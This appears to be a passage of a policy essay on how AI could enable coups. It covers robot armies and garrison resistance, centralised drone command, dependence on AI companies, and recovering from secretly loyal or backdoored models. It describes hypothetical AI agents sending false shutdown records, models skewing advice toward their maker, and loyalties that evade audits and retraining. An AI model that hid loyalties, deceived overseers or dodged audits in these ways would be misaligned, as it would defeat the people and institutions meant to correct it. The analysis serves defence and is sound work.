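| None | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Thresholds 3 and 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Thresholds 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 |

With one garrison replaced, proof of the plot brings all nine human garrisons into resistance. If the plotters also replace the garrison with threshold 4, the same proof leaves only three garrisons resisting. The next human garrison originally needed five others to be resisting before it would join, and it now needs four. If the plotters needed to keep resistance below five garrisons, the point of no return would come when the second set of machines went into service. Eight tenths of the army would still be human then, and most of it would dislike the plot.

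Real armies are unlikely to be this fragile. If there were two garrisons at each threshold from 0 to 4, replacing any one of the ten would leave the other nine resisting. Nobody, including the plotters, knows the thresholds in advance. The example also leaves out the damage the machines could do to resisting garrisons and the possibility that opponents could switch the machines off. But it shows why the share of an army that machines have replaced is a poor predictor of how much resistance would remain.

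### What autonomous forces would change

The plotters in Moscow called off their assault because they expected soldiers to refuse. With machines that obey any order from the right person, they could have gone ahead. Davidson and colleagues note that existing military AI systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for complying with the law. If machines replace the operators too, nobody will have this responsibility unless the machines take it over.

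Machines could also refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people. A robot trained to do so wouldn't need to guess which side would win or fear being shot for choosing the wrong one, so its threshold in the garrison example would be zero. But an army would have to accept machines that sometimes disobey a commander who insists that an order is legal. Davidson and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to trust AI with such decisions, especially in unclear cases. They also warn that a plotter with superior AI could search for a legal argument that the machines would accept, perhaps a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

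Replacing soldiers with machines could also make recruitment safer for plotters, since any human officer they approach may report them. Davidson and colleagues think armies are unlikely to buy machines trained to take part in coups. More likely, nobody will have trained the machines for this situation, so even the plotters won't know in advance what the machines would do. This uncertainty would deter some plotters. But someone with a copy of the software could privately run it through thousands of simulated coups and learn which units would obey, without telling anyone who might expose the plot.

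Defection would also work differently. Human armies tend to change sides unit by unit, as news and rumours spread. The guards who retook the palace in Caracas had been under Carmona's government for only a day. Machines that do not respond to news would not gradually abandon a failing plot. However, if they all run the same software, whoever controls its updates or its passwords could make the whole force change sides at once. If a parliament or an independent officer can revoke the plotters' access within an hour, exposure might defeat a robot army faster than it could defeat a human one. But if only the plotters can send valid commands, exposure may have no effect on the machines.

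With an automated force, the point of no return depends more on when opponents lose their last means of stopping the machines than on when the machines arrive. Those means include control over passwords, software updates, communications, ammunition, fuel and repairs. If a robot needs a human mechanic every week, the mechanic has some power over the plotters, at least until other robots can do the repairs. Machines secretly loyal to the plotters would be harder to stop, because opponents could not be sure that a new password or update had worked.

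It is less clear how large a share of the force plotters would need. Davidson and colleagues use the past coups carried out by small forces to argue that machines could threaten a state well before they make up most of its army. They add that plotters might not need machines to fight for them if they could stop the other side's machines from intervening, for example by hacking them or by giving the head of state authority to ground them. If AI from a single company designs most of an army's systems, many may share security flaws, so plotters who found a few of these flaws could disable a large part of the army.

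But the small coups don't show that ten robots could do what ten soldiers did in Ghana. Those soldiers could hope that others in the army would accept them, because they were fellow soldiers and some of their comrades shared their complaints. Officers who saw a chief executive's robots around the parliament might expect the rest of the military to be as horrified as they were, and in Singh's account that expectation would help resistance succeed. Plotters who relied on machines alone might therefore need much more force than those with friends in the army. A sitting president with robots would be better placed, since many officers are used to obeying the president and might not realise at first that a coup was under way.

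If Capozza is right about closeness to power, where autonomous weapons are located also matters. A few hundred robots guarding the president and the parliament could be more useful in a coup than a large fleet of unmanned ships. Counting all of a country's autonomous weapons would miss this difference.

Governments that fear coups have long protected themselves by keeping several armed forces that can check one another. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) used data on security forces and sixteen case studies to show that this makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers an incentive to resist and less because it makes it hard for the forces to coordinate. Two robot forces might not check each other this way, because robots have no careers, budgets or regimental pride to defend. For the check to work, the forces would need different commanders, each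 of whom would lose out if the other force took over. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

### Military automation in late 2026

No army is yet close to the garrison example. People still launch, repair and rearm drones like those used near Bakhmut, and human soldiers would still have to occupy the capital. A plotter could use today's drones to kill particular people or frighten others, which might influence a coup whose outcome was already in doubt.

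The command structure for these weapons is changing faster than their autonomy. In July 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the creation of a single manager for the military's unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to advance autonomous and robotic weapons across all the services and is due to start work late in 2027 (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*).

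Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo of 30 November that set a timetable for bringing the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The headquarters should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The two officials in charge of the project, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth. They want the command to have some of the powers of a separate armed service and planned to discuss these with Congress by the end of December.

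The Pentagon gives ordinary military reasons for the Autonomous Warfare Command. It wants cheap drones in large numbers and thinks its existing structure has delayed them. There is no sign that anyone intends to use the command at home. The command also won't hold all the drones, because each service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo also includes instructions to the services on careers in robotics, so the Pentagon evidently expects people to keep operating these weapons.

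A single headquarters could still reduce the number of people whose cooperation a plotter would need. Today an illegal order to use many kinds of drones at once would have to pass through several services, each with its own officers, lawyers and technicians. A joint headquarters could put more of that authority in one chain of command. But Congress may find one headquarters easier to supervise than dozens of programmes, and one set of rules on refusing illegal orders could cover them all. The United States already has a single command for its nuclear forces, although nuclear weapons would be of little use for occupying a capital.

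A new command of this kind needs an act of Congress, but West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't pass one, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This may be a routine precaution against delay, but it means the executive branch could begin to centralise control of autonomous weapons before legislators have decided who may command them and for what. These rules would be much easier to set while the machines still depend on large human crews. The details to watch are how many machines one person can direct, who else can stop them, and whether any of them start guarding government buildings in place of people.

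### An army larger than the state's

Superior force does not always decide who prevails, as Parliament's dismantling of the East India Company shows. The company began as a group of London merchants and came to rule much of India. By the early nineteenth century it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. Parliament ended most of its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, made it give up trading altogether in 1833, and transferred its territories and army to the Crown in 1858. The company contested the transfer with a petition drafted by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for it. It ceased to exist in 1874.

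The events of 1858 are weak evidence by themselves. Much of the company's largest army had mutinied the year before, and the company had needed the Crown's troops to survive. The reforms of 1833 are a better test, because the company's army was then intact and still larger than Britain's. As far as anyone knows, the directors didn't consider using it against Parliament.

The East India Company's directors had good reasons not to fight Parliament. Their soldiers were thousands of miles from London, and the Royal Navy controlled the sea between. Most of the soldiers were Indians who served for pay and had no cause to fight over who governed Britain. The directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where the courts could reach them and their property, and some of them sat in Parliament. The company's right to rule came from a charter that Parliament renewed every twenty years, and the government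 had rescued the company with a large loan in 1773. Parliament had tightened its control gradually since then, so the directors never faced a single moment when they had to choose between submitting and fighting.

The East India Company never tried to seize the British state, so its history can't show what would have happened if it had. It does show that an organisation can own the larger army and still be unable to use it against the people taking its power away. Parliament could discipline the company because it depended on Britain more than Britain did on it. An AI company with a robot army could be in a stronger position, because its machines might already be in the capital and would not need a reason to fight. But its directors would still be within reach of the courts, and its factories and data centres would still need electricity, suppliers and customers.

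## Dependence on an AI company's systems

An AI company that runs a country's payments, hospitals and air defences might be much harder to discipline than the East India Company was, even if it owned no weapons. Its opponents could have proof of a plot and the legal authority to stop it, and still decide that using that authority would do unacceptable harm. The plotters' power would then be entrenched before they had openly seized anything.

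### What opponents can do to a company

A board can dismiss a chief executive within hours, and police can arrest one once they have a warrant. But the company's AI agents may keep following their existing instructions, and an accomplice may know the same passwords. The engineers who understand the systems may also walk out in protest, leaving the board with no one who can run them.

Cutting the power to a data centre stops its machines, but many data centres have diesel generators with fuel for a day or two, and some have their own gas turbines. The police would have to shut these down on site as well as call the grid operator. A large company also spreads its work over many sites, some of them abroad. The weights of a model, which are the numbers that training produces, fit on a few hard drives, so plotters with a copy could start again wherever they found enough chips. The power cut would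 also cut off every innocent customer in the same building.

A ban on sales is milder. It deprives plotters of income and of new places to install a secretly loyal model, but it has little effect on copies that customers already run themselves or on how the company uses its models internally.

The government could also take over the company and keep its services running under new managers. This is attractive when a country can't do without the company, but the government needs a law that allows it. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no power to do so. In September 2008, the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac over a weekend, under a law passed about six weeks earlier. It replaced both chief executives, but the staff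 kept working and the companies kept operating. Taking over an AI company would be harder because the new managers would also need to know whether its models were still acting for the old managers.

Before using any of these measures, opponents have to estimate the harm it would cause, and they may rely on the company's own AI for the estimate. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, a council of officials and AI executives directs American AI development by 2032, using systems built on the technology of a company called Apex. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind the country's AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the president drops the proposal. The models' output is subtly skewed to further Apex's interests, but weaker AI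 can't detect this. The president can still block the merger but has no reliable way to judge whether to do so.

### A test for irreplaceable systems

Whether users could survive without a system depends on two lengths of time: how long they can manage without it (M) and how long they need to replace it (R). If R is longer than M, the difference is the time they would spend without a working service:

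Gap = R − M

Suppose a benefits agency could process claims by hand for 30 days before the backlog overwhelmed its staff, and would need 180 days to switch to another supplier's AI. If it turned off its current AI system today, it would face 150 days without service.

The agency could avoid the gap by keeping the old system running while it prepared the new one. It would work on the replacement for 150 days, then switch the old system off and do the work by hand for the last 30 days. Organisations normally change suppliers this way, but it would be dangerous if the supplier were plotting a coup, because the suspect AI would stay in place for another 150 days. That adds more than 21 weeks to the response lag, and the plot in the earlier worked example needed only 20 weeks from start to finish. If the agency's system were essential to that plot, even exposing the plot on its first day would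 be too late, unless the agency accepted the loss of service.

The harm done while a system is off matters more than how long it takes to replace. An office that uses AI to summarise reports could go without it for 150 days with little harm, but a hospital could not go 150 hours without a way to order drugs. For the purpose of stopping a plot, a system is irreplaceable if going without it until a replacement is ready would do more harm than the people who could switch it off would accept. How much harm they would accept depends partly on what they think the plotters will do. Officials who would never close a payment system over a contract dispute might close it to prevent a dictatorship.

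The agency can change both numbers before any emergency. The figures below are invented, like those in the example.

| Situation | Days it can manage by hand | Days it needs to switch | Days without service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 180 | 150 |
| Experienced staff have left | 5 | 180 | 175 |
| Staff practise working by hand | 60 | 180 | 120 |
| A rival's system already has security approval | 30 | 60 | 30 |
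| Practice and an approved rival | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The approved rival fails too, because it shares a component | 30 | 180 | 150 |

The table probably understates the damage from losing skilled staff. An agency that has replaced its clerks with AI has nobody to do the work by hand and perhaps nobody who remembers how it should be done, so checking a replacement system takes longer. Shared components are harder to notice. Two suppliers may rent the same data centre, or one may have used the other's AI to write its software. A fallback that depends on the suspect company in this way may fail when the agency needs it.

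Switching is also much harder for a whole country than for one agency. Suppose one company does half of a country's AI work, and its rivals do the other half and have room for a tenth more than they do now. If the government shut the first company down, the rivals could take on only a tenth of its work straight away. Somebody would need to have decided in advance whether hospitals, banks or the army came first.

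Open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, reduce dependence on AI companies because no supplier can withdraw them. They usually lag behind the best private models, but a fallback only has to be good enough to keep the service going. For defence, how good it has to be depends on the attacker. An older model that processes benefit claims well can still be useless against a newer model that is breaking into the agency's computers.

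### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a whole country could end up dependent on one company for its defence. Her argument, written in June 2026, has roughly these steps:

1. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need AI to fix security flaws as fast as AI can find them. Auditors, police forces and armies may follow.
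2. The leading companies are only a few months apart.
3. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in capability.
4. The leader's AI could then be so far ahead that neither human institutions nor any rival's AI could defend against it.
5. Police and armies would have to rely on the leader's AI for protection, including protection from the leader.
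6. If that AI obeyed the company or its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents.

The third step could work as follows. Suppose one company is three months ahead, and research at each company becomes nine times faster once its AI reaches a certain level, which is about the pace in Davidson's scenario of three years' progress in four months. In the three months before its rival reaches that level, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 27 months at the old rate. Its lead in capability therefore grows from three months to 27. If research became only twice as fast, the lead would grow to six months.

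Cotra acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, and that customers can treat ChatGPT and Claude as nearly interchangeable. This is good evidence that a government could replace one company's AI with another's today. It's weaker evidence about the future, because her argument starts from a small lead and would hold even if that lead, measured in months, never grew. The gap between public models may also differ from the real one, since companies keep stronger models to themselves.

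A better objection is that the rapid progress might end quickly, as 80,000 Hours suggests, and let the others catch up. In the example, once the leader slowed to the old pace, its rival would still be improving nine times faster and would return to a three-month lag three months later. The country would depend on a single company only temporarily. A plotter could do a great deal in that time, but would have to finish before the rival caught up.

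Cotra's fifth step also doesn't necessarily follow from the fourth. A government may not need equally good AI to stop a company if it can still send police to the data centres. Armed police can shut down a system much cleverer than they are by cutting its power, provided that it hasn't persuaded them to leave it alone, copied itself elsewhere or taken over the defences they rely on. Whether the police can act in time therefore matters as much as how far ahead the company is.

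Cotra also considers a company that keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. Outsiders would never come to depend on this AI, so switching it off would do them little harm, but they might not learn that it existed until the weapons had been built. Outsiders can more easily watch a company that sells its best AI to everyone, but shutting that company down would hurt them more.

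This complicates Cotra's proposal to require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. The rule would prevent exclusive access, but it could spread one company's AI through the whole economy. She also proposes that companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for a chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. An outside body would have to check both. She is less hopeful about keeping several companies level with one another. That would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe.

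A commenter called Linch replied that governments were more likely to take over AI companies, partly or fully. The president or their staff might then decide what values the most advanced models should have. A takeover would stop a plot by the company's chief executive, but it could also be the main step in a plot by a president.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had clear authority to do this. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit, so shareholders could not vote the directors out.

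Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Monday Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, announced that it was hiring Altman and would welcome his colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

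The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not keep the company going without its staff. The employees could leave together because Microsoft had offered them jobs and already had the computing power they would need. They also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board had no comparable fallback and went through two interim chief executives in three days.

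But the episode is a poor test of exposure. Nobody had accused Altman of plotting to seize power, and the directors gave the staff almost no evidence for their decision. Many employees may have seen a popular leader dismissed for no stated reason. If the board had shown them proof of a secret loyalty in the company's models, some would probably have backed the board, and the rest would have found it harder to explain why they wanted to leave.

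If AI agents had been doing most of OpenAI's work, a letter from the remaining employees would have mattered much less. The agents couldn't have moved to Microsoft unless somebody copied them there. If they obeyed whoever the board appointed, the directors could have dismissed Altman on Friday and had a working company on Monday. If they obeyed Altman, the directors would have had the legal right to run the company but no way to do it. Automation could make a board much stronger or powerless, depending on who controls the agents when the board votes.

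### The Pentagon tries to replace Claude

Unlike OpenAI's board, the Pentagon had to replace an AI system it was already using, after a dispute with Anthropic in which nobody claimed that the company was planning a coup. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions, but the dispute began over two that it kept, which forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

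By February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had realised how risky this was after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January and Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether the raid had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the software refused to work during the next operation. He told defence secretary Pete Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders were alarmed to find that they had no alternative, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026).

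At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

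Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label about an hour later and signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

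Estimates of the time needed varied widely. A source quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* said that changing the model itself was simple, but that security approval, rebuilding the tools around the model and teaching people how the new one tended to go wrong were slow. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) estimated that it would take three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool on classified networks. A contractor quoted by Air Force Times (2026) thought that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The United States had gone to war with Iran the day after Trump's order, and in mid-March a senior official said that it would take more than a month even to start moving its Iran operations off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI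 Feud, Official Says* (2026).

The Pentagon's move off Anthropic's tools took about seven months. Michael said in June that it was roughly two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. By 10 September it was about 90% complete, and Maven, the military's main system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). According to a Korean report, the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because so many systems contained Claude (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

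On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, though the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. In November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

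In practice, Anthropic could not make the government stop using its AI, though the government could choose to stop. The company could not view, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, according to evidence that the government did not rebut in the district court. Its restrictions on use existed only in a contract. To change the model, it would have had to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would then test. This arrangement would make it hard for a chief executive to turn the army's AI against it by remote control. It would offer less protection against a secret loyalty already in the model when it arrived, unless the tests could find it.

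The seven months are a misleading guide to how the Pentagon would cope with a plot, because it kept using Claude in a war throughout the phase-out and the supplier had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. If officials had found a secret loyalty in Claude on 27 February, they would have had to keep using a compromised model in the war or go without one, perhaps for the three months that Defense One's sources expected.

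The military could probably have managed without Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it wasn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon. One official told Air Force Times that when staff lost access, some went back to searching large sets of data by hand in Excel. The official considered this wasteful, but the work continued.

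The same people also caused delay. Some Pentagon staff put off replacing Claude because they preferred it, and one federal agency's technology chief planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle. Proof of a coup plot would presumably have made them hurry. If AI had already replaced these workers, they could not have stalled, and AI agents might have rebuilt the software much faster. But there would have been no staff to fall back on Excel, and if the agents were copies of Claude, the Pentagon would have been relying on the system it suspected to carry out that system's replacement.

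Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its view of Anthropic. The Pentagon now uses models from several companies, which should make the next replacement faster. But in April, while it was removing Claude, other agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, which the company was offering for defence against hackers. The court order cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. This fits the first step of Cotra's argument. Officials who had banned a company's products still wanted its newest one, because they needed strong AI to defend their computers.

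### The June 2026 withdrawal

The Commerce Department acted much faster. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered access by foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that, according to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safety controls.

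One department had done this alone. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear what had changed.

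The government could make a leading AI company withdraw its best products within a day. The disruption was tolerable because customers could use older Claude models or a rival's. If hospitals and power stations had depended on Fable 5 with no fallback, Lutnick would have found it much harder to decide to sign the letter.

The order would have been less useful against a plot inside the company. It restricted exports and access by foreigners, so it would not by itself have stopped a few American executives from using the models in private. It could even have helped them by cutting off outside users and foreign colleagues who might have noticed something wrong. Stopping such a group would require controlling the computers as well as banning sales.

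The government also relied on Anthropic's staff to carry out the order. If AI agents loyal to the chief executive ran a company, they might close its public service but keep the models running internally, and send the department false records of a full shutdown. Inspectors would need their own access to the data centres, or at least to independent records of electricity use.

A president planning a coup could use a similar order to take the most capable AI away from the public and reserve it for loyal agencies. During the restrictions, the Commerce Department authorised release of the models to specific trusted partners. There is no evidence that Lutnick wanted anything beyond security. In June 2026, officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. If a government did this to every leading company at once, its opponents would have no equally capable AI for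 examining what it was doing.

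## Whether AI systems can be trusted again after exposure

If the authorities prove that an AI system secretly serves one person, they know whom to arrest, but the arrest doesn't change the system. Copies in ministries and weapons would still be loyal to the plotter. When Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models in June 2026, customers could fall back on older Claude models. If the problem had been a secret loyalty, somebody would have had to check the older models for it before customers used them.

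Responders have to find the loyalty, remove it, and show that it is gone from every copy and from every later model the system helped build. In ordinary software, they could look for the malicious lines and delete them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and nobody can simply read off which of them make it loyal. The evidence that exposed the plot may not help much. A message in which a chief executive orders an AI system to plant a loyalty might be enough for a conviction, but it wouldn't show whether the order worked, or in which models.

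### Inherited loyalties

AI companies already use each generation of models to build the next. Anthropic has Claude models generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents and assess newly trained models (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). A disloyal model could do damage in any of these jobs. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) lists poisoning future models' training data as a pathway to catastrophic harm.

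People check only a small part of this work. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. The paper is mainly concerned with AI that has acquired bad goals by accident and passes them on to its successors, but a planted loyalty could spread in the same way. Reading more of the data might not be enough. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reported that models had picked up traits, such as a liking for owls and a taste for violence, from other models' data that never mentioned those traits.

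Suppose a plotter makes one model secretly loyal to them. Each loyal model helps build two more in the next generation, and both inherit the loyalty. Each model runs in 50 places, and old models stay in service. After exposure, a team can replace ten installations a week.

| Generations before exposure | Loyal models in the newest generation | Loyal models in total | Installations to replace | Weeks of work |
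|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 150 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 350 | 35 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 750 | 75 |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 1,550 | 155 |

Each extra generation more than doubles the work, so by the fifth generation the work would take about three years. Inheritance may not be this reliable. If each new model had only an 80% chance of inheriting its builder's loyalty, about 16 of the 31 models would be loyal on average. But responders wouldn't know which ones, so they would still have to check or replace all 31.

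The team doesn't need to replace all 1,550 installations to stop a coup. If 30 of them control weapons, police communications or the company's own AI research, the team could replace those first, in three weeks. The response lag would then be three weeks, even if the rest of the repair took years. This works only if responders know which installations matter and can do without them until the replacements are ready.

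Software written by a disloyal model may also need replacing. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine that Chinese intelligence corrupts a popular AI coding system in 2028 so that it adds subtle security flaws to American software. The company behind the system discovers this nine months later. By then the system has written nearly all new code, and nobody can tell the safe parts from the flawed ones, so government and industry have to rewrite years of work.

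### Auditing the model

Responders would probably start with an audit, because it is the cheapest option and might show which models are safe to keep. Auditors need access to the model and its training data, as well as testing tools that the suspect AI didn't build. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from an independent source, since an attacker might have compromised the company's own monitors.

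Treutlein and colleagues tested an audit on two harmless models and three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A researcher with an automated auditing system identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated system alone caught only one of the three sabotage models. Nobody had trained those models to hide what they were doing, so a real secret loyalty would probably be harder to find.

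In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a study of whether auditors could detect secretly loyal test models. Telling the auditors whom the models served improved detection, but detection stayed low overall. Checking the training data worked well. The auditors tested the models only through their behaviour, and Lamerton and Roger think methods that look inside a model may do better.

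Exposure often reveals whom the AI serves, which auditors would otherwise have to guess. Even without exposure, the list of suspects is fairly short. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on how such attacks might work, estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, such as company leaders and senior officials, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 others if auditors include every insider with access to training.

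Signs of favouritism don't prove a plot, however. In July 2025 xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to be looking up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. Musk runs xAI, but the company said the behaviour was unintended and arose because the model could identify its maker.

Proving that a model has no secret loyalty is much harder than proving that it has one. Suppose responders think there is a 50% chance that a model is secretly loyal, and their audit catches 30% of secretly loyal models and never flags a clean one. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model is secretly loyal falls only to 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). An audit that caught 95% of such models would lower it to about 5%. That risk might be acceptable in a system that sorts mail, but few generals would accept it in a fleet of armed drones.

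### Retraining it

Developers could try to remove the loyalty by training the existing model further, which needs far less computing power than building a new one. Results with backdoors, which are simpler than loyalties, are discouraging. Lamerton and Roger cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training, and training against the bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 small models in November 2026. A general method worked no better than random changes. A method based on the trigger did better, but the users of a compromised model wouldn't normally know the trigger.

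Removal may still become practical. The Russian news site SecurityLab reported the same month that researchers had found a way to disable backdoors before anyone set them off. Responders also have an advantage after exposure, because a plotter who has lost access to the model can't react to their methods. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) treats it as an open question whether defenders who move last could remove a loyalty without knowing the password that triggers it.

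The more thorough option is to train a new model from scratch. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by early 2027, and the work could take months. Retraining also requires clean data, clean code, and people or AI systems that responders trust to run the process. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is fairly optimistic about this option. A harmful goal that arose by accident may reappear in retraining, but somebody has to put a secret loyalty there, and that person may now be in prison. This reasoning fails if the new model learns from data the old one produced.

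### Going back to a clean version

Restoring an older version is much faster, because the model already exists. Responders need to know when the plotters planted the loyalty, and they need an earlier copy that the plotters could not have altered. A developer can show that a copy is unaltered by depositing its hash with an outsider. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. But a matching hash proves only that the model has not changed since the deposit, and it will also match if the plotters corrupted the model before then.

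The main drawback of reverting to an older model is lost capability. Pistillo and colleagues put the pace of AI progress at roughly a doubling every four months, so by that measure a year-old model would have about an eighth of the capability of a new one. Responders who aren't sure when the plot began have to choose how far back to go. An older version is more likely to be uncompromised but less likely to be capable enough for the work they need, especially if that work is defending a network against the newer model.

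### Using another supplier's AI

A rival company's AI avoids many of these problems because one plotter is unlikely to have corrupted several companies' models. It is also less likely to have inherited the loyalty by accident because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, the hidden transfer of traits through harmless-looking data works only between models derived from the same base model. But the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, and switching doesn't repair software that the old AI has already written.

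Models from rival companies can help before the switch is complete. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests giving the same problem to models from several companies and investigating any discrepancies. This fails if one plotter has compromised every company, or if one company is so far ahead that no other model can check its work. According to the essay, one company will more likely than not pull ahead in this way.

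### Training records and stored versions

Developers can retrain safely only if they know which data to leave out. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where each piece of training data came from and, if an AI produced it, which model did so. Developers could then discard everything the suspect model had produced, even if nobody could recognise poisoned data. Without these records, they would have to guess what to discard or throw away all recent data.

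| What responders have | What they can do |
|---|---|
| A complete training record and a clean older version | Run the older version now, and build a new model from it without the suspect data |
| Only a complete training record | Train a new model from the beginning without the suspect data |
| Only a clean older version | Run it now, but rebuild its successors without knowing which later data is safe |
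| Neither | Use another supplier's AI, or keep the suspect system under close restrictions |

The restrictions in the last row belong to a field called AI control, which aims to get useful work from a model that may be disloyal. Banerjee and Aarne list measures such as logging everything the model does, giving it only narrow tasks and isolating it from other systems. These could let a benefits agency keep processing claims for a few months. They would work poorly on a suspect model that is much cleverer than its guards or that already controls weapons.

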